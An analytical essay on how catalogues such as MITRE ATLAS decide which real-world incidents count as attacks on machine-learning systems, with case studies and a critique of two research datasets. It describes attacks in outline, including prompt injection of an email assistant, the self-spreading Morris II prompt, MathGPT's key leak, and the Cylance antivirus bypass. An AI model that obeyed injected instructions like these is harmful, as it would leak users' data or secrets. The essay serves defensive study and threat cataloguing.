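# Criteria for counting real-world attacks on deployed software as attacks on machine-learning systems

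## What a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems is

A catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems records how people have attacked software that contains a component trained on data. Security staff use such catalogues to plan their defences. The American nonprofit MITRE maintains one called ATLAS. Its first edition, in October 2020, had seven entries. One concerned Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company whose misconfigured code repository let an outside researcher register an account and read the source code. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020) says of this episode that "No Adversarial ML techniques were used", so its inclusion needs some other justification.

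Editors face the same difficulty with many other reports. They have to decide whether the attacker touched the trained component, whether anyone was using the target, whether the attack worked, whether the attacker had the model in mind, and how good the evidence is. Much of this depends on distinguishing the model from the system around it.

### The model and the system around it

An engineer runs a learning algorithm on training data to produce a model, a program that takes an input and returns an output, such as the probability that an email is spam. A model is usually not enough on its own for practical use, as *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) points out. The paper describes a machine-learning system as a pipeline in which a preprocessing step prepares the input, the model evaluates it, further processing turns the model's result into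 a decision, and the system gives its output.

A spam filter first strips out a message's formatting and turns the words into numbers. The model uses these to compute a score, say 0.93. A hand-written rule then compares the score with a threshold, perhaps after checking a list of trusted senders, and the message goes to the junk folder. In this example, only the scoring comes from training, and the rest is ordinary code that can have the same bugs as any other software.

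Apruzzese and colleagues note that a machine-learning pipeline may contain several models, and that some inputs never reach any of them. For example, network intrusion detection software typically first compares traffic with a list of known attack signatures, and sends any matches down a path that doesn't use machine learning. An attack on that path is still an attack on a machine-learning system, even though the model plays no part in it.

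It can be hard to tell from outside which part of a system failed. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if the people whose behaviour it takes as input cannot readily see it operate, and get feedback that is late or mixed up with the effects of other software. A spammer whose message gets through knows that the system let it pass, but not whether the model misjudged the message or the trusted-sender list was out of date. An editor working from an outsider's report often can't tell either.

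Writers in the field use "system" in different senses. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that the word may refer to the organisation or society around a technology as well as to its hardware and software. "An attack on an AI system" can therefore mean an attack on any of these.

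### Four ways of attacking a model

In NIST's taxonomy, the term "adversarial machine learning" covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems. Four types of attack often come up in arguments about what belongs in a catalogue.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output. For example, researchers have altered images of stop signs so that a vision model classified them as speed-limit signs.

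Poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the data the model learns from. A spammer who slipped his own messages into a filter's training set, labelled "legitimate", would train the filter to let that kind of mail through. Vassilev and colleagues also count direct tampering with a model's parameters (the numbers set during training) as poisoning.

Model extraction is copying a model's behaviour by querying it. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, sent sentences to public translation services and trained its own model on the sentences and their translations until it translated nearly as well as the services did. Vassilev and colleagues instead define extraction as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters. In 2020 MITRE used "extraction" only for copies that closely matched the original and "replication" for rougher ones, including the Berkeley copy.

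Prompt injection is an attack on language models. An application's designer writes instructions for the model, the software combines them with text from other sources, and the model receives everything as a single text. An attacker who controls some of that text can insert their own instructions. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. If the assistant does so, the injection has worked. The 2020 catalogue did not include prompt injection. MITRE and Microsoft addressed generative AI and large language models in an update that MITRE announced in November 2023 (MITRE, 2023).

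The definitions are still changing. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor to its taxonomy (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which act on their own towards a goal, and is open for comment until 18 December.

Many AI systems are also open to attacks that resemble traditional hacking, including attacks on the platforms that run them. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude these from their taxonomy and leave them to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. By that division, the Clearview leak does not belong in a list of attacks on machine learning. MITRE and its partners had used a different division in 2020, in large part because of the model they were following.

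### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

That model was MITRE ATT&CK, which MITRE began in 2013 to document what persistent attackers do inside corporate Windows networks. It is a threat taxonomy, an organised catalogue of the ways attackers act, and defenders use it to classify attacks and plan against them. The catalogue is organised by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* about ATT&CK gives the example of an intruder who wants credentials such as passwords (the tactic) and dumps them from a computer where they are stored (the technique).

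A case study in such a catalogue describes one attack and maps its steps to techniques. One of the seven case studies from 2020 concerns Proofpoint, a company that sells email protection. Two researchers noticed that its product wrote its model's scores into the headers of the emails it handled. They used those scores to train a copy of the model, then searched offline for messages that the copy would misjudge. With what they learned, they wrote malicious emails that the real product scored favourably. Copying the model (extraction) had led to getting past it (evasion). Microsoft reported from its own experience that stealing a model was likewise not the attacker's end goal and led to evasion.

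*MITRE ATT&CK*, by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, describes the design of the ATT&CK catalogue, partly as a guide for people building similar catalogues for other technologies. Blake Strom, the lead author, is later listed among Microsoft's contributors to one such catalogue, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft and MITRE released it in October 2020 with contributions from eleven other organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch.

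MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* was written for security analysts. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and that analysts tended to regard the risk as futuristic. The matrix uses the layout of ATT&CK, which analysts already knew, so that they wouldn't have to learn another. *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* argues that machine learning needs a separate matrix because its vulnerabilities arise from limitations inherent in the learning algorithms, whereas ordinary vulnerabilities belong to particular software and hardware.

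That argument alone would favor a narrow catalogue. But Microsoft also found that attackers combine the new techniques with old ones, such as phishing and moving from machine to machine inside a network. In another of the seven entries, for example, Microsoft's red team, in-house testers who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, targeted an internal service of Azure, its cloud platform. The testers used a valid account to find the model file and the training data. They searched offline for inputs that the model would misjudge, then replayed those inputs through an exposed interface. An editor who recorded only the machine-learning steps would leave out the use of the valid account, which might have been the easiest step for a defender to stop. This seems a good reason to record the ordinary steps of a mixed attack. It is less clear whether this also justifies including attacks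 made up only of ordinary steps.

The matrix was renamed ATLAS, for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, in spring 2021, when Citadel AI, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined in releasing a second version (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*). Christina Liaghati of MITRE explained that it needed a stronger name for more people to adopt it. When the website opened in June, the data held 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021). Fourteen of the 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, which suggests that people attacking machine-learning systems have mostly the same goals as other intruders.

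### The founding rules

The authors of the 2020 matrix invited outsiders to send in new case studies, and asked them to consider three conditions first. In substance these were:

1. The attack exploits one or more vulnerabilities in a way that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system.
2. The target is a production, commercial machine-learning system. It may be a cloud service, or it may run on a customer's own device.
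3. The contributor has permission to share the information or has already published it, and practises responsible disclosure, which normally means warning the maker of the software before telling the public.

The three properties in the first condition are the standard ones in computer security. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can access restricted information, such as training data or a model's parameters. Integrity means that the system works as intended and attackers cannot manipulate its outputs. Availability means that users can use the system promptly and reliably. Extraction is an attack on confidentiality, and evasion is an attack on integrity. Poisoning can damage integrity, or availability if it makes the model useless to everyone. Attackers can use prompt injection against all three.

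The first condition refers to the *system* and does not require the fault to lie in the model or the attacker to know any machine learning. Read literally, it covers the Clearview case, because an outsider who reads the private code and credentials of a facial-recognition company has breached the confidentiality of a machine-learning system. But the same reading would also cover a similar breach at almost any company that sells a product with a model inside it, and there are now a great many such companies.

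The second condition requires a system to be both in production and commercial. A hospital that has built a model for its own wards and relies on it daily has a production system, but hardly a commercial one. The third condition concerns the contributor's conduct rather than the attack. At the launch, VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* reversed this condition, saying that contributors would keep permission to republish their work. The condition can keep a serious attack out of the catalogue because the only people who know about the attack are not free to talk.

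These conditions applied to later additions. The first cases had been chosen for variety. A draft of MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020) from a week before the release describes them as real-world attacks on production systems, selected to cover four ranges.

- The attacks were to include evasion, poisoning, model replication and the exploitation of traditional software flaws.
- The attackers, or "personas", were to run from average users through security researchers and machine-learning researchers to a fully equipped red team.
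- The deployment types were to take in machine learning sold as a service, models in the cloud, models on an organisation's own premises, and models on devices at the edge of a network.
- The uses were to include security products as well as things like chatbots, where security is not the point.

The seven cases fill these ranges as follows.

| Entry | Kind of attack | Who carried it out | Target |
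|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Traditional software flaw | Security researcher | Code repository of a facial-recognition company |
| GPT-2 | Model replication | Machine-learning researchers | OpenAI's language model |
| Proofpoint | Replication, then evasion | Machine-learning researchers | Email protection |
| Tay | Poisoning | Ordinary Twitter users | Microsoft's chatbot |
| Azure service | Evasion, by way of a valid account | Microsoft's red team | Internal cloud service |
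| Edge AI | Evasion | Microsoft's red team | New product for devices at the edge |
| Face identification | Evasion with a physical patch | MITRE's red team | Commercial face-identification service |

Clearview is the only one of the seven cases that consists entirely of a traditional flaw. Without it, the authors would have had no pure example of a kind of attack they had set out to cover, which probably explains its inclusion better than any of the three conditions. But that reason concerns the collection as a whole, and it gives an editor little help in deciding whether to include the next leaked repository.

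The list of personas also has no place for criminals. The cases were presented as evidence that attacks were now being seen "in-the-wild", meaning by real adversaries, but researchers or testers carried out six of the seven. Only the Twitter users who set out to deface Tay fit that description. The first entry about attackers with something to gain came that December from the Chinese company Ant Group. The attackers had impersonated their victims by feeding doctored video to a face-recognition check.

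The first seven entries also don't all meet the conditions set for other contributors. The researchers who rebuilt GPT-2 worked from public documentation and finished before OpenAI had released the full-size model they were reproducing, so it is hard to identify a production system that they attacked. The Azure service was internal to Microsoft.

Later practice moved further from the 2020 conditions. According to a description of MITRE's *ATLAS*, the catalogue rests on real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research", but MITRE's ATLAS fact sheet lists only observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. Those conditions are therefore best read as founding rules and are a poor guide to what the catalogue admits today. Academic research can show that an attack is possible without targeting a production system, and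 the second condition would have excluded such an attack.

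## How candidate attacks are found and collected

A catalogue's editors can only judge attacks that somebody noticed, wrote down and let them see. Candidates may come from public submissions, confidential sharing between companies, red-team reports, published research, news reports, public lists of software flaws, or the logs of companies that run models. These sources tend to yield different kinds of attack, so a catalogue's contents depend partly on where its editors look.

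### Public submissions

The outsiders who send case studies to MITRE may be victims, researchers or companies that sell security products. A submitter close to the attack can supply details that others would struggle to reconstruct, as Ant Group did in its entry on the doctored face-recognition videos. As Liaghati and Baker (2024) retell it, two people in China made the videos from black-market photographks and played them through a cheap modified phone. They used the resulting accounts and a shell company to send invoices through the local government's tax system, and stole $77 million.

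A company that finds an attack on its own product has little to gain from making it public, and writing a case study takes work. Public submission probably suits researchers and security firms best, since they build a reputation on what they find. The September 2025 release of MITRE ATLAS contained 33 case studies, including a new one from a user (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). MITRE has since tried to make submitting easier. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report new workflows for proposing case studies and techniques, and a move to monthly releases.

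Companies that work with MITRE also pass on leads. In *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) credit Verizon with pointing out the X user Pliny the Prompter, who repeatedly posts jailbreaks (ways of getting a generative model to break its safety rules).

### MITRE's confidential scheme

A company that won't disclose an attack publicly may still describe it in confidence, for example through the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which MITRE (2024) announced on 2 October 2024. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research organisation, developed the initiative with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. It covers accidents as well as attacks.

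Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. Liaghati and Baker explain that organisations share incidents under a data-sharing agreement and that MITRE keeps the reports in a protected database. MITRE can anonymise the data and pass it to a "trusted community" of contributors. It considers each submitter's organisation for membership in that community but doesn't guarantee a place. According to Colter and colleagues, the useful information in a report concerns the affected AI artefacts, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was discovered. The report format builds on STIX 2.1, a standard for exchanging information about cyber threats.

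The victim's own security staff will often be the first to see such an attack. The scheme can therefore collect reports of attacks that would never make the news, but only from organisations able to recognise them. Anonymity can also lead to double counting. If a software vendor and its customer both report the same break-in, MITRE can compare the original reports, but a company that receives both without names may count two attacks.

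In late 2024, Liaghati and Baker were still asking organisations to beta test the scheme's submission system, and they labelled their picture of a dashboard "notional". In May 2025, *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed faster sharing of anonymised incidents as one of four aims for the project's next phase. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reviewed that phase. They listed more than 20 new case studies and a first "Rapid Response Report", a quicker way of analysing emerging incidents, but did not mention the sharing scheme or give the number of incidents received.

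The people who run a confidential scheme have good reason to say little about its contents, so a lack of public information doesn't show that nobody uses it. The scheme's effect on the public catalogue is also hard to judge. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) had planned to expand ATLAS through incident sharing, but it isn't clear from Cunningham and Dotter's account whether any of the 20 case studies began as a confidential report.

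### Red-team reports and published research

A red team knows about its attack from the start and can record every step, including the ones that failed, which victims rarely can. But editors may never hear about the failures. Liaghati and Baker asked companies to submit "successful red teaming exercises", and an editor who receives only successes can't estimate how often attempts fail. The testers or their employers also choose the target, and a test may begin with access that a criminal would first have to obtain.

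Red teams and researchers can also contribute attacks that no criminal has tried. In 2024, MITRE added one such demonstration, Morris II, which is a prompt that spreads like a computer worm. It reaches an email assistant in an incoming message and makes the assistant leak personal data and copy the prompt into its automatic replies, which carry it to other people's assistants.

Academic authors also report attacks that they carried out themselves. They tend to give more detail than other reporters about the model, the method and the success rate. Colter and colleagues mention one case in which researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 examples of ChatGPT's training data. Research is a poor source for routine crime, though, because a fraudster's reuse of a five-year-old trick is hard to publish as a paper, even if it does more damage than a new attack.

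### News reports, vulnerability records and logs

Journalists usually learn of an attack from the victim, the police or a researcher. They write about the people and money involved and often leave out the technique. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, relies heavily on such stories. One describes how poachers got past a South African park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos. An editor would want to know whether the poachers fooled a model or walked around the cameras, but a reporter covering the killings has little reason to ask. News reports also tend to miss attacks without a visible victim, such as the covert copying of a model.

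Vulnerability records describe weaknesses in software. The best-known list is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which MITRE runs for the US government. Each entry identifies a product and its weakness, but it is not evidence of an attack, because the weakness may have been recorded before anyone exploited it. CVE can also fail as a list of weaknesses, as it did with Ray, a program for running AI workloads.

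By default, Ray let outsiders run jobs on other people's machines without checking that they had permission. Colter and colleagues report that attackers used this weakness for seven months to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. MITRE calls the case ShadowRay. The weakness had a CVE number, but security scans left it out because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature, so a company that relied on its scanner would have missed it. It is less clear how far the CVE list covers weaknesses in models themselves. Liaghati and Baker describe a working group that was still trying to clarify which AI vulnerabilities belong in it.

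A company that runs a model for others may be the only one able to notice an attack made up of ordinary-looking queries. Its logs can show which account sent which inputs, when, and what the model returned. In model extraction, for example, each query may look like a customer's, and the copying becomes apparent only from the pattern across thousands of queries. Intel stressed the value of this kind of logging to MITRE's project. But outsiders see only what the company decides to release, and the logs are rarely enough to establish what the sender intended.

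Some attacks may also involve no provider that could keep a log. Standard Chartered pointed the project to language models whose parameters attackers can obtain and modify. Attackers who do this on their own computers leave no trace with the developer.

### Two research datasets

Researchers who want a larger sample combine several of these routes. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) assembled what they called 89 real-world attack scenarios. They took all 15 case studies then in ATLAS and 14 mostly well-known papers from 2010 to 2021. They also ran a crawler on the AI Incident Database for the years 2018 to 2022, using keywords such as "attack", and it returned 64 records, or 60 without duplicate rows.

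They then read the descriptions and coded each case by hand. They noted whether the attacker threatened confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker knew about the model, whether the attack had a specific target, and which tactics it used and in what order. Where the source did not name the model, they searched the web for it.

This step removed all but 13 of the 60 incident records, because the rest involved no tactic or technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK. Merging different reports of the same event reduced the 13 to eight. The main table therefore has 37 cases rather than 89.

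Even those eight are mixed. One is the theft of $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by code on a blockchain, and did not involve machine learning. Another is a military drone that attacked soldiers in Libya, possibly without human control. In a third, fraudsters used a cloned voice to rob a bank, so AI was their tool. Only the report about the poachers and two about Tesla's driving software seem to describe attacks on a machine-learning system. The word "attack" is a poor filter because journalists use it for all of these.

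The papers have a similar problem, since some of them do not describe attacks. Tidjon and Khomh coded the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks as an attack that evades a model, but "adversarial" there refers to a training method in which two models compete so that one learns to produce realistic data. They also included a paper about Parseval networks, which are a defence.

Some of the classifications rest on guesses. Tek Fog was an app for manipulating social media in India, and Tidjon and Khomh wrote that it "may" use a language model such as GPT-2. Their table of models lists GPT-2 for Tek Fog without the "may".

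Both authors took part in a larger study in December 2025. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) counted 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from the literature. They searched the incident database much as before, but extended the search to 2024, and got 254 results. Of these, 18 involved a known tactic or technique, and 12 remained after they removed duplicates.

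To search the literature, they started from the same 14 papers and had a language model write a query. An article had to match a general term such as "threat", a phrase such as "machine learning security", and a type of attack such as "data poisoning" or "adversarial example". The search returned 4,820 articles, and they drew 300 at random. A system built on GPT-4o then retrieved relevant passages and extracted techniques, vulnerabilities and stages of development. The 55 "threats" from the literature are the distinct techniques this system found, not individual papers or attacks.

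Both studies also looked for weaknesses in popular machine-learning projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and both give the number of projects as 854. But in the 2025 study, the search for projects with more than 1,000 stars (users' marks of approval) returned 916, and the authors kept 834. They searched the projects' discussions of reported problems for "cve", "vuln", "threat", "attack" and "secur", and extracted 897 distinct CVE numbers, which they then checked. The most common type of flaw was denial of service, which makes software crash or stop responding. The project with the most reported vulnerabilities was a collection of Python tutorials, which shows how different this part of the study is from a record of attacks on systems in use.

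Neither team tested whether its collected attacks worked. Both relied on written descriptions, and Foundjem and colleagues left a large red-team campaign and a comparison with incident post-mortems to future work.

### What the proportions measure

The two datasets look very different when broken down by source.

| Source | 2022, headline count | 2022, cases coded | 2025, headline count |
|---|---|---|---|
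| ATLAS | 15 (17%) | 15 | 26 (28%) |
| AI Incident Database | 60 (67%) | 8 | 12 (13%) |
| Literature | 14 (16%) | 14 | 55 (59%) |
| Total | 89 | 37 | 93 |

Differences in counting could explain why papers seem to have gone from a small minority to a clear majority of the collected attacks in three years, even if attackers' behavior did not change. The 2022 headline total includes all 60 search results from the incident database, most of which proved unusable, while the 2025 total includes only the 12 that passed the filter. If Foundjem and colleagues had counted all 254 of their results, the incident database would supply about three quarters of their total. They also counted individual techniques for the literature but whole cases for ATLAS, so an article that describes four techniques could add four entries, while an ATLAS case study with eight steps adds one.

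On either count, most of the material from outside ATLAS depends on what journalists and academics chose to publish. If a bank handles a break-in without disclosing it, the break-in will not appear in either dataset unless someone leaks it. The proportions therefore reflect what gets published and are weak evidence of how often each kind of attack occurs.

Counting papers alongside incidents affects the findings. Tidjon and Khomh report that the most common tactic was "ML Attack Staging", which means preparing an attack on a model, for example by crafting misleading inputs. It occurs 30 times in their table, and appears in all 14 papers but only four of the eight incidents. Including more papers would therefore make attackers seem to spend more of their time on machine learning.

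The same goes for the models under attack. In 2022 the most frequent targets were convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. In 2025 they were transformers, the type of network behind large language models, which accounted for 25% of cases, compared with 19% for convolutional networks. Foundjem and colleagues recognized that popular models might turn up more often, and tried to correct for this by converting their counts into percentages. But a model type's share of reported cases still rises with its popularity. Correcting for popularity would require dividing each count by the number of models of that type in use, which is much harder to find out.

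Gaps in the data can be just as misleading. Tidjon and Khomh cite a survey in which gradient boosting machines, which combine many decision trees, were the most popular models, yet none of the attacks they collected targeted one. They suggest that the usual methods of computing misleading inputs need smooth functions, which decision trees don't provide. This may well explain what researchers choose to study, but a fraudster who changes one answer at a time on a loan application doesn't need a smooth function, and could be attacking such models regularly without appearing in the literature.

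### Duplicates and circular reporting

Combining sources also makes it easy to count an attack twice. Tidjon and Khomh removed duplicates within the incident database, but the eight incidents they kept include both a report by Tencent's Keen Security Lab on Tesla's Autopilot and a story about stickers on the road that made Autopilot swerve. Both almost certainly describe the same research, since Tencent ran the sticker experiment.

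Duplicates between sources are harder to spot. The ATLAS case studies include the Berkeley group's copying of translation services. Tidjon and Khomh found the group's paper when they looked up which model the case involved. That paper is also one of the 14 from the literature that they present as attacks ATLAS had not documented, so the same work appears both as an ATLAS case and as one missing from ATLAS.

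The 2025 study uses the same 14 papers as the 2022 study, and the first eight of its 12 incidents appear to be the eight from 2022, in the same order and with nearly the same coding. The other four are all prompt injections. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two studies, for instance that training and inference are among the most targeted stages, is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate samples would be.

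Foundjem and colleagues seem to have carried over even an arithmetic mistake from Tidjon and Khomh. Eight incidents and 14 papers make 22 new scenarios, but Tidjon and Khomh give the total as 32, with 17 techniques and 13 tactics. They apparently got 13 by adding seven tactics from the incidents to six from the papers, although only eight of them are distinct. Foundjem and colleagues count 26 new scenarios in their results, but their conclusion repeats the totals of 32 scenarios, 17 techniques and 13 tactics.

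Both teams offer their new cases as additions to ATLAS. If MITRE accepted them, the next researchers to combine ATLAS with the incident database and the literature would find the same cases again. Several sources would then seem to confirm an attack that only one newspaper had reported. Editors can guard against this by tracing every report to whoever first observed the attack and listing later reports under a single entry.

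## Whether the machine-learning component was attacked

Once editors have traced a report to its first observer, they can ask what the attack had to do with the model. The 2020 conditions are little help here, since they only require damage to a machine-learning *system*. An attack can be connected to a model in at least three ways:

- It exploits what the model learned. A spammer finds words that a filter has come to associate with honest mail and adds them to a scam.
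- It reaches the model's data, weights (another name for its parameters) or inputs through an ordinary software flaw. A thief guesses an administrator's password and copies the file that holds the weights.
- It hits software that merely hosts a model. A criminal takes over a server that happens to run a spam filter and uses it to mine cryptocurrency.

An attack did not exploit learned behaviour if it would have succeeded unchanged after the owner replaced the model with a hand-written program that does the same job. This replacement test is a thought experiment to aid analysis, and isn't a rule of ATLAS or any other catalogue.

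"The same job" has to mean the same task, done competently but not necessarily with the same mistakes. A program that reproduced every score of a spam filter would also reproduce its mistakes, so every attack would succeed unchanged. Against a program that may make different mistakes, the thief with the guessed password still succeeds. The spammer probably fails, unless the programmer happened to trust the same words. Poisoning fails because a hand-written program has no training data to corrupt.

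### Clearview AI

A researcher from the security firm spiderSilk registered on Clearview's misconfigured code repository and found credentials that opened the company's cloud storage. The storage held 70,000 video samples, released and unreleased versions of the company's apps, and access tokens for its Slack workplace chat.

If Clearview had matched faces with a hand-written program, the researcher could have registered the same account and read the same files. The leak therefore didn't depend on anything the model had learned, and at most it exposed the model's data through an ordinary software flaw.

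MITRE's current entry adds two steps that nobody is known to have taken. According to the entry, adversaries "could have" downloaded training data and studied the code, then compromised later releases and degraded the face recognition. The 2020 entry included neither step. The current entry also omits the earlier statement that no adversarial technique was used. Both versions describe the same leak, so the current one looks more like an attack on a model only because MITRE has added what might have followed.

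Both versions also claim that a bad actor with access to the training data could cause any misclassification they liked in the deployed model. This seems too strong. An attacker who can read the training data can build a copy of the model and search it for mistakes, but to plant a particular mistake, they would have to change the data and wait for Clearview to retrain. The entry also does not establish that Clearview had trained anything on the videos.

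Other databases' labels also fit this kind of leak poorly. AVID (2023), the AI Vulnerability Database, puts Clearview under "supply chain compromise", a term that usually refers to tampering with something the victim gets from a supplier, which did not happen here. In a similar case from August 2026, the people-search service ClarityCheck had left over 9 million facial images in misconfigured cloud storage. The OECD's *ClarityCheck AI-Powered Face Search Service Exposes 9 Million Biometric Images* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor, with AI-generated text that does not represent the OECD's official views. It attributes the exposure to the AI system's "malfunction", but the face search may have been working properly.

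### ShadowRay and the exposed containers

In the ShadowRay case, attackers used Ray's missing permission check to run jobs on other people's computer clusters. MITRE's entry starts one step earlier, when the attackers searched the internet for Ray dashboards, which by default accept connections from any network.

Researchers at the security company Oligo examined the exposed clusters and found credentials for cloud accounts, OpenAI, the payment company Stripe and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They also found reverse shells, which let an intruder keep issuing commands from outside, and programs mining cryptocurrency. The entry's figure of almost $1 billion is the value of the compromised machines, not the users' losses.

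A cluster running weather simulations would have been just as exposed and just as useful for mining cryptocurrency, so most of what Oligo saw was an attack on software that merely hosts models. But according to the entry, intruders could also have collected production models and data, or used the Hugging Face tokens to replace a victim's models with malicious ones. Anyone who did so reached the model itself through an ordinary software flaw. The campaign's many victims need not all have suffered the same kind of attack.

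Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four of the five vulnerabilities that researchers reported. It left the fifth, a missing permission check, because it intends Ray to run only inside a safe network. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a later, second campaign that exploited the missing check to turn clusters into a self-replicating botnet (a network of hijacked computers). By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first discovery, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*.

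Another infrastructure case, AML.CS0028, involved models more directly. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro looked for exposed registries, which store container images (packages holding a program and everything it needs to run). They found over 8,000 registries, about 70% of which let outsiders make changes. They downloaded more than 20,000 images containing 1,453 different models and had full access to the weights.

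Those steps happened, and they would have affected hand-written programs in the same registries too. The remaining steps are hypothetical. An adversary "could" alter a model's weights and put the container back under its old name, and the victim's automated systems could then install it. Trend Micro nevertheless describes the case as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack". NIST's taxonomy would count tampering with weights as poisoning, but MITRE's steps don't record any actual tampering.

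### The Cylance bypass

Cylance sold antivirus software in which a neural network scored each file, from about −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. In 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber found a way to make the software accept known malware.

In MITRE's account, the researchers read public talks and patent filings, obtained the product, and switched on detailed logging that showed how it scored files. While working out which attributes raised or lowered a score, they found a second model that could override the main one. They then combined attributes of harmless files with malware, and the second model overrode the main one.

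If that is right, the override would still let the malware through even if a hand-written detector replaced the main model, so the attack did not exploit what the main model had learned. That leaves the question of whether the override was itself a learned component. MITRE calls it a "secondary model". Skylight compared it to a list of exceptions. It held a few dozen reference points for known families of programs and measured how close a new file came to each. The measurement is mathematical, but a programmer might write a list of exceptions by hand.

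Skylight Cyber's own report, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), gives a different account. The researchers considered imitating a file on the approved list but decided that this had little chance of working, because the comparison used thousands of features and some were extremely hard to change. Instead, they used the list only as a clue to a possible bias in the main model. If Cylance had once needed to make an exception for a certain program, they reasoned, later training might have led the model to score anything resembling it too favorably. They added harmless material from such a program to a hacking tool, and the main model's score for the tool went from −852 to 999.

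On this account, the attack depended on an association the model had learned in training. Programmers writing a detector by hand would have no reason to make it trust malware for containing pieces of that particular program, so the attack would most likely fail against it. The replacement test therefore gives opposite results depending on which description of the attack an editor uses. Skylight's seems the better one to follow because it is first-hand, is far more detailed, and includes the score before and after.

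Others also placed the fault in the model. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) acknowledges that Cylance's arrangement for approving files was unusual, but treats the over-reliance on specific details as a common weakness of machine learning. AVID files the case under "adversarial example", meaning an input designed to mislead a model. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, called the bypass an attack on Cylance's machine-learning mechanism.

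The vendor's Cylance team denied that this was a universal bypass and described it as a way past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances (BlackBerry, 2019). Cylance made some of its repairs outside the model, in the parser, which is the ordinary code that reads a file and extracts its features. It added controls there to detect manipulation. It also strengthened the model against features that carried too much weight and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center still expected attackers to be able to evade detection using the remaining features.

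### The camera hijack

In the face-recognition fraud that Ant Group reported, the result of the replacement test depends on how the doctored video got into the system. To verify a user, the face-recognition software requested the camera picture from the phone's operating system. The attackers had modified the operating system to send that request to a "virtual camera" app. They registered an account in the victim's name, and when the check began, the app supplied a video of the victim's face with blinking added.

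Swapping the camera feed did not require exploiting a machine-learning weakness. Any program that relied on the phone's camera feed would have received the same false video. But the system also had to accept an animated photograph as a live person. A hand-written check that only looked for blinking would have accepted it too, while a stricter one might not have. Whether this step exploited a machine-learning weakness therefore depends on which hypothetical hand-written check the system is compared with.

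The face matcher also may not have made a mistake. The video did show the victim's face, so "match" was the correct output. If a learned component failed, it was the one that checked for a live person, and MITRE doesn't explain in its entry what that component had learned to detect. MITRE classifies the step as evasion of a model, which is reasonable but goes beyond the recorded facts.

The same doubt applies to the case of a man who took at least $3.4 million in Californian unemployment benefits using other people's identities. He put photographs of himself in a wig on forged driving licences, then wore the wig in the selfies he sent to the verification company ID.me. MITRE lists this as evasion too, although the software correctly matched his selfie to the licence photograph, since both showed the same man.

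### Where the test gives no clean answer

Model extraction is a harder problem for the test. If the translation services that the Berkeley group copied had run on excellent hand-written rules, the group could have copied them in the same way, so by the test the attack did not exploit learned behaviour. Yet the group copied exactly what the owners had paid to have their models learn, and few people would leave extraction out of a catalogue. The test excludes extraction because it picks out attacks that depend on a model having learned something badly, and extraction works best on a model that has learned well.

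The test often can't be run for prompt injection, because nobody knows how to write by hand a program that could replace a general language assistant. The test works better when the job is narrow. In one ATLAS entry, for example, the web application MathGPT used the language model GPT-3 to turn users' maths questions into code, which the application then ran. A user wrote instructions that made the model produce code revealing the application's secret access key.

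A hand-written translator of maths questions would have rejected those instructions as not being maths, so the attack exploited learned behaviour. But the application also ran whatever code it received on a machine where the key was unprotected, which would be bad design no matter who or what wrote the code. The attack needed both weaknesses, so an entry that mentioned only one would mislead readers.

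Finally, some attackers want a model to work as its maker intended. In another entry, criminals broke into companies through a flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and found credentials for cloud accounts. They tested which language models the credentials unlocked and set up a relay for selling access. The unauthorised use could cost a victim thousands of dollars a day. The criminals didn't fool, copy or change any model, but it would be odd to call the models incidental, since their output was the product for sale.

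### The narrow view

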